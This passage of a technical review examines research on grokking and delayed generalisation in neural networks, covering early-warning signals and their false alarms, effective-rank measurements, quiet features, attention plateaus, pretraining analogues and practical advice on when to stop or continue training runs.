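Golwala takes this control over the timing as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. But the simple law gives roughly the same times without using ILDR, so the experiment mainly confirms that η and λ control how quickly the model generalises. Making the same changes at other times would test whether the flag matters. The reported delay is also puzzling, because the settings are described as returning to normal after 500 steps, and so short an interruption should not delay generalisation by 10,000 steps.

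### False alarms

Golwala reports lead times only for runs that eventually generalised, so we can't tell from them how often ILDR rises in a network that never generalises. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested a different signal on both runs that generalised and runs that did not. They tracked the distribution of a transformer's confidence in the correct answer across 100 training examples, and raised an alarm when a simple linear model could no longer describe how this distribution was changing.

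Among 17 new runs on modular addition, the alarm went off before grokking in four of the five that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also in six of the 12 that did not. Of the runs with an alarm, 40% grokked, compared with 14% of those without one and 29% overall. Training stopped at step 6,000, so some of the false alarms may have come from runs that would have grokked with more training. On another set of random starts, the same rule raised almost no alarms and missed every run that grokked. Wang and colleagues offer the signal as a way to find periods worth inspecting and say it is not a universal predictor.

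Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that a warning signal can stop working when the training procedure changes. In 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST, a forecast based on the weight norm worked for ordinary training but gave no lead time when the experimenter controlled the norm. A forecast that combined several signals also failed because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms.

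Some of the arithmetic runs formed the relevant internal structure but never generalised. These runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their test accuracy rose, and none of the forecasts Howe tried kept false alarms below 5%. A measure that correctly detects the features can therefore still wrongly predict that a run will generalise.

### Measurements taken at the moment of grokking

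Researchers often describe a generalising circuit from a checkpoint saved when test accuracy jumps. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested whether the network has finished changing by then. The test used the effective rank of the embeddings, which counts how many directions they use, giving less weight to weak ones. If the singular values are σᵢ, and qᵢ is the share of σᵢ² in the total, the effective rank is

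exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give 1.38.

Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication mod 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the weight norm at a different level in each set of runs. When test accuracy reached 90%, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. The rank took about another 17,000 steps to settle, roughly as long as the network had taken to generalise.

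The effective rank measured at the jump can also miss later differences between networks. At the lowest norm, the effective rank was 46 at the jump and 42 at the end, and test accuracy never quite reached 100%. At a slightly higher norm, it was 48 at the jump but later fell to 12 as the network compressed its embeddings.

The overestimate was smaller in transformers, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value in the longest experiment. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the fall in rank had happened by the time the network generalised. Adding layer normalisation reduced that share to 25%. Truong had guessed that this was because normalisation makes a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, but an experiment planned in advance to test this contradicted it.

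The final rank can be misleading too. In some runs with weak weight decay, the rank levelled off at about 22 after grokking and much later fell to about 4. Truong's audit therefore automatically checks whether the network fully generalised, whether the run was long enough, and whether the final rank had levelled off. The audit guards against a possible error, but Truong names no published study that drew a false conclusion from an early reading.

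These results show that much of the reorganisation can come after the plateau, so a high effective rank is poor evidence that nothing useful has formed. Other measures change earlier. Truong cites work in which a Fourier measure reached its later level about 1,700 steps before grokking.

### Features that form before the loss falls

Hidden progress also occurs in networks that have not yet fitted their training data. Training and test performance are both poor during the plateau, then improve together. This is not grokking, because the network has no memorised solution for a better one to replace. But researchers can use such networks to check whether useful features can form without improving the output.

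In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search, using each training example at most once. On several tasks, the loss hardly moved for a long time and then dropped. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. In binary addition, the probes could detect carries before the loss dropped, an example of what they call quiet features.

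Binary addition shows why learning a correct feature may not improve the output. Each output bit is 1 when two input bits and a carry add up to an odd number. If the inputs are random and the network uses only two of these three quantities, it can predict the output bit no better than chance. The loss can fall only when the network combines all three.

To test whether the features matter, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction that a probe reads and compared the result with removing a random direction:

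| Task | Feature removed | Original loss | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | Below 10⁻⁸ | Below 10⁻⁸ | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

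The tiny original losses show that these networks had already solved their tasks. The ablations therefore show that a finished network uses most of the features, but they don't show that the features did anything during the plateau. In the second row, a probe could detect a feature that the network didn't depend on, at least in the ablated direction. Many quiet features also became harder to detect in networks trained with more computation, so early features may be temporary.

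### Slow attention in transformers

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, give stronger evidence because they intervened during training. In their main task, a one-layer transformer had to copy the first number of a sequence and then add each neighbouring pair mod 17, so that 3, 5, 9 becomes 3, 8, 14. They trained it on new random sequences at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorise.

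During the plateau, the network learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number, but mostly repeated a single number in its other outputs. Neighbouring outputs rarely matched at the start, but within about 50 steps around 80% of them were identical. The hidden states at different positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the network was producing almost the same features for positions that needed different answers.

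The bottleneck was attention, the part of a transformer that decides which earlier positions to use. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 and had clearly increased before the loss dropped. They then changed it directly:

- Multiplying attention on the correct positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau and reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6.
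- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau and the period of repetition.
- Starting with the finished attention pattern and training the later layers removed the plateau, but starting with only the finished embeddings or the finished middle layers did not.

Unlike a progress measure, this experiment can separate the cause of the plateau from changes that accompany it. However, the experimenters had to know the correct positions in advance. The bottleneck also differs from the one in modular addition, where improving the embeddings shortened the delay.

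Gopalani and Hu found similar symptoms early in the training of language models. In four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity of hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. So the collapse isn't confined to small tasks, but Gopalani and Hu did not test whether slow attention caused it in the larger models.

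### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

Pretraining trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of which it sees about once. There is no small training set to fit perfectly and no matching test set, so researchers must first decide what would count as grokking.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model whose layers contain many subnetworks called experts. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by accuracy on benchmark questions after brief fine-tuning. They paired groups of training texts with similar questions and found that accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking, because different groups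 changed at different times.

The sharpness of these jumps is weak evidence because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint at which the answers became consistently correct, so accuracy within a group has to jump at that checkpoint. A low loss also doesn't prove memorisation, since the model may have learned to predict a text well from similar ones.

They also tracked which experts each text passed through. After the loss levelled off, different texts began to take more similar routes, and this similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 or above in all four subject areas. But any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few checkpoints. The analysis began only after accuracy had started its sustained rise, so it did not test whether this similarity can predict the rise in advance.

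Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the OLMoE study for lacking a validation set and for using fine-tuning, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. Their own study compares two sets of grammar questions. Each question tests whether the model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", than to an incorrect one, such as "Paula reference Robert". A question counts as exposed if either version of its key phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

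In 2,000-step training runs of small models with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% on exposed questions 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed ones. For five of the six kinds of grammar that met the selection criteria, the delay in at least two runs was longer than random splits of the questions would usually produce. The sixth showed no delay.

The random splits rule out group size as the explanation, but not differences in difficulty. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. The model could also have learned the grammar of the unexposed questions from other sentences that follow the same rule. The study supports a short delay between familiar and unfamiliar phrases, much shorter than the delay in modular addition.

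Muckatira and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the grammatical features was higher after the model generalised, whereas the rank of the embeddings in Truong's study fell. The two studies measured different things, so neither a rising nor a falling rank is a general sign of progress.

Forecasting works better when researchers know which component an ability depends on. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. An attention head that looks at the previous symbol formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the order in which runs formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned the ability. In ten further runs, the text had no repetition, so the models could not learn the ability, and the method gave no false alarms. In another language, where the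 previous symbol was useful for a different reason, it gave false alarms in all ten runs without repetition. These disappeared when the method also required early signs of copying.

In public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, the same component also appeared before the ability. But each model configuration has only one run, so these checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining.

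### Replacing old features when the data change

A network trained on early data sometimes generalises worse on later data than a network that starts afresh, which researchers call primacy bias. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, suggest that primacy bias and the plateau before grokking both occur because the network keeps features that don't suit the task. In grokking these are the random initial features, and in primacy bias they are features learned from the earlier data.

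Their remedy is to raise the effective learning rate, which measures the size of an update relative to the weights. For a network whose output does not depend on the overall size of its weights, this rate is η/‖w‖² under gradient descent and η/‖w‖ under optimisers such as Adam. Doubling the weights cuts the rate to a quarter under gradient descent and to half under Adam, so the features change more slowly.

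Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer on 20% of the addition table mod 117, at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 made the network generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps on the plateau, while raising it to 0.001 did not. They held the weight norm roughly constant, which is further evidence that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall.

Changing the features was not enough to make networks generalise. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, networks with a high effective learning rate and a fixed norm failed to generalise until weight decay also shrank the scale of the normalised values. Measuring how fast the features changed would have wrongly suggested that these networks were learning to generalise.

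The same method worked on CIFAR-10, where networks trained first on 10% or 50% of the images and then on all of them reached the same final accuracy as networks trained on all the images from the start. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the benefits varied from one video game to another, and high learning rates sometimes made training unstable. These results are stronger evidence that the problems share a remedy than that they share a cause, because a higher learning rate has many effects besides replacing features.

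### Deciding whether to stop or continue

A flat test curve is not enough reason to stop a run that has fitted its training data if similar runs have generalised late. A rising progress measure strengthens the case for continuing if it has predicted success in the same set-up and stayed low in runs that failed. If it has not been shown to stay low in failed runs, a rise shows only that something in the network is changing.

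After a flag, it is safer to keep training until held-out performance levels off than to stop early. In Golwala's five tests, stopping 200 steps after the flag cut training steps by an average of 19%, but four of the networks had a test accuracy below 40%. Studying the finished circuit may require training for much longer, while saving checkpoints in case of anti-grokking.

The absence of a signal is harder to interpret. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) suggests that a network is unlikely to grok if its spectral entropy, which is closely related to effective rank, stops falling. Relying on this is risky, because in Truong's transformer with layer normalisation, most of the fall in embedding rank came after the network had generalised. Unless the experimenter knows how often a measure misses runs that go on to grok, a fixed training budget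 is a more defensible reason to stop.

When several runs need the same computers, even an imperfect measure can help decide which to continue first. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) recommends using its forecasts for image classifiers to support such decisions, not to stop runs automatically. Another option is to save a checkpoint and raise the learning rate in a copy, which tests whether the network can still leave the plateau and takes less compute than starting again.

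The evidence does not justify extending a large language model's pretraining in the hope that a flat benchmark score will suddenly rise. The clearest delays lasted a few hundred steps in small models, and the study of a larger model selected its examples in a way that made jumps inevitable.
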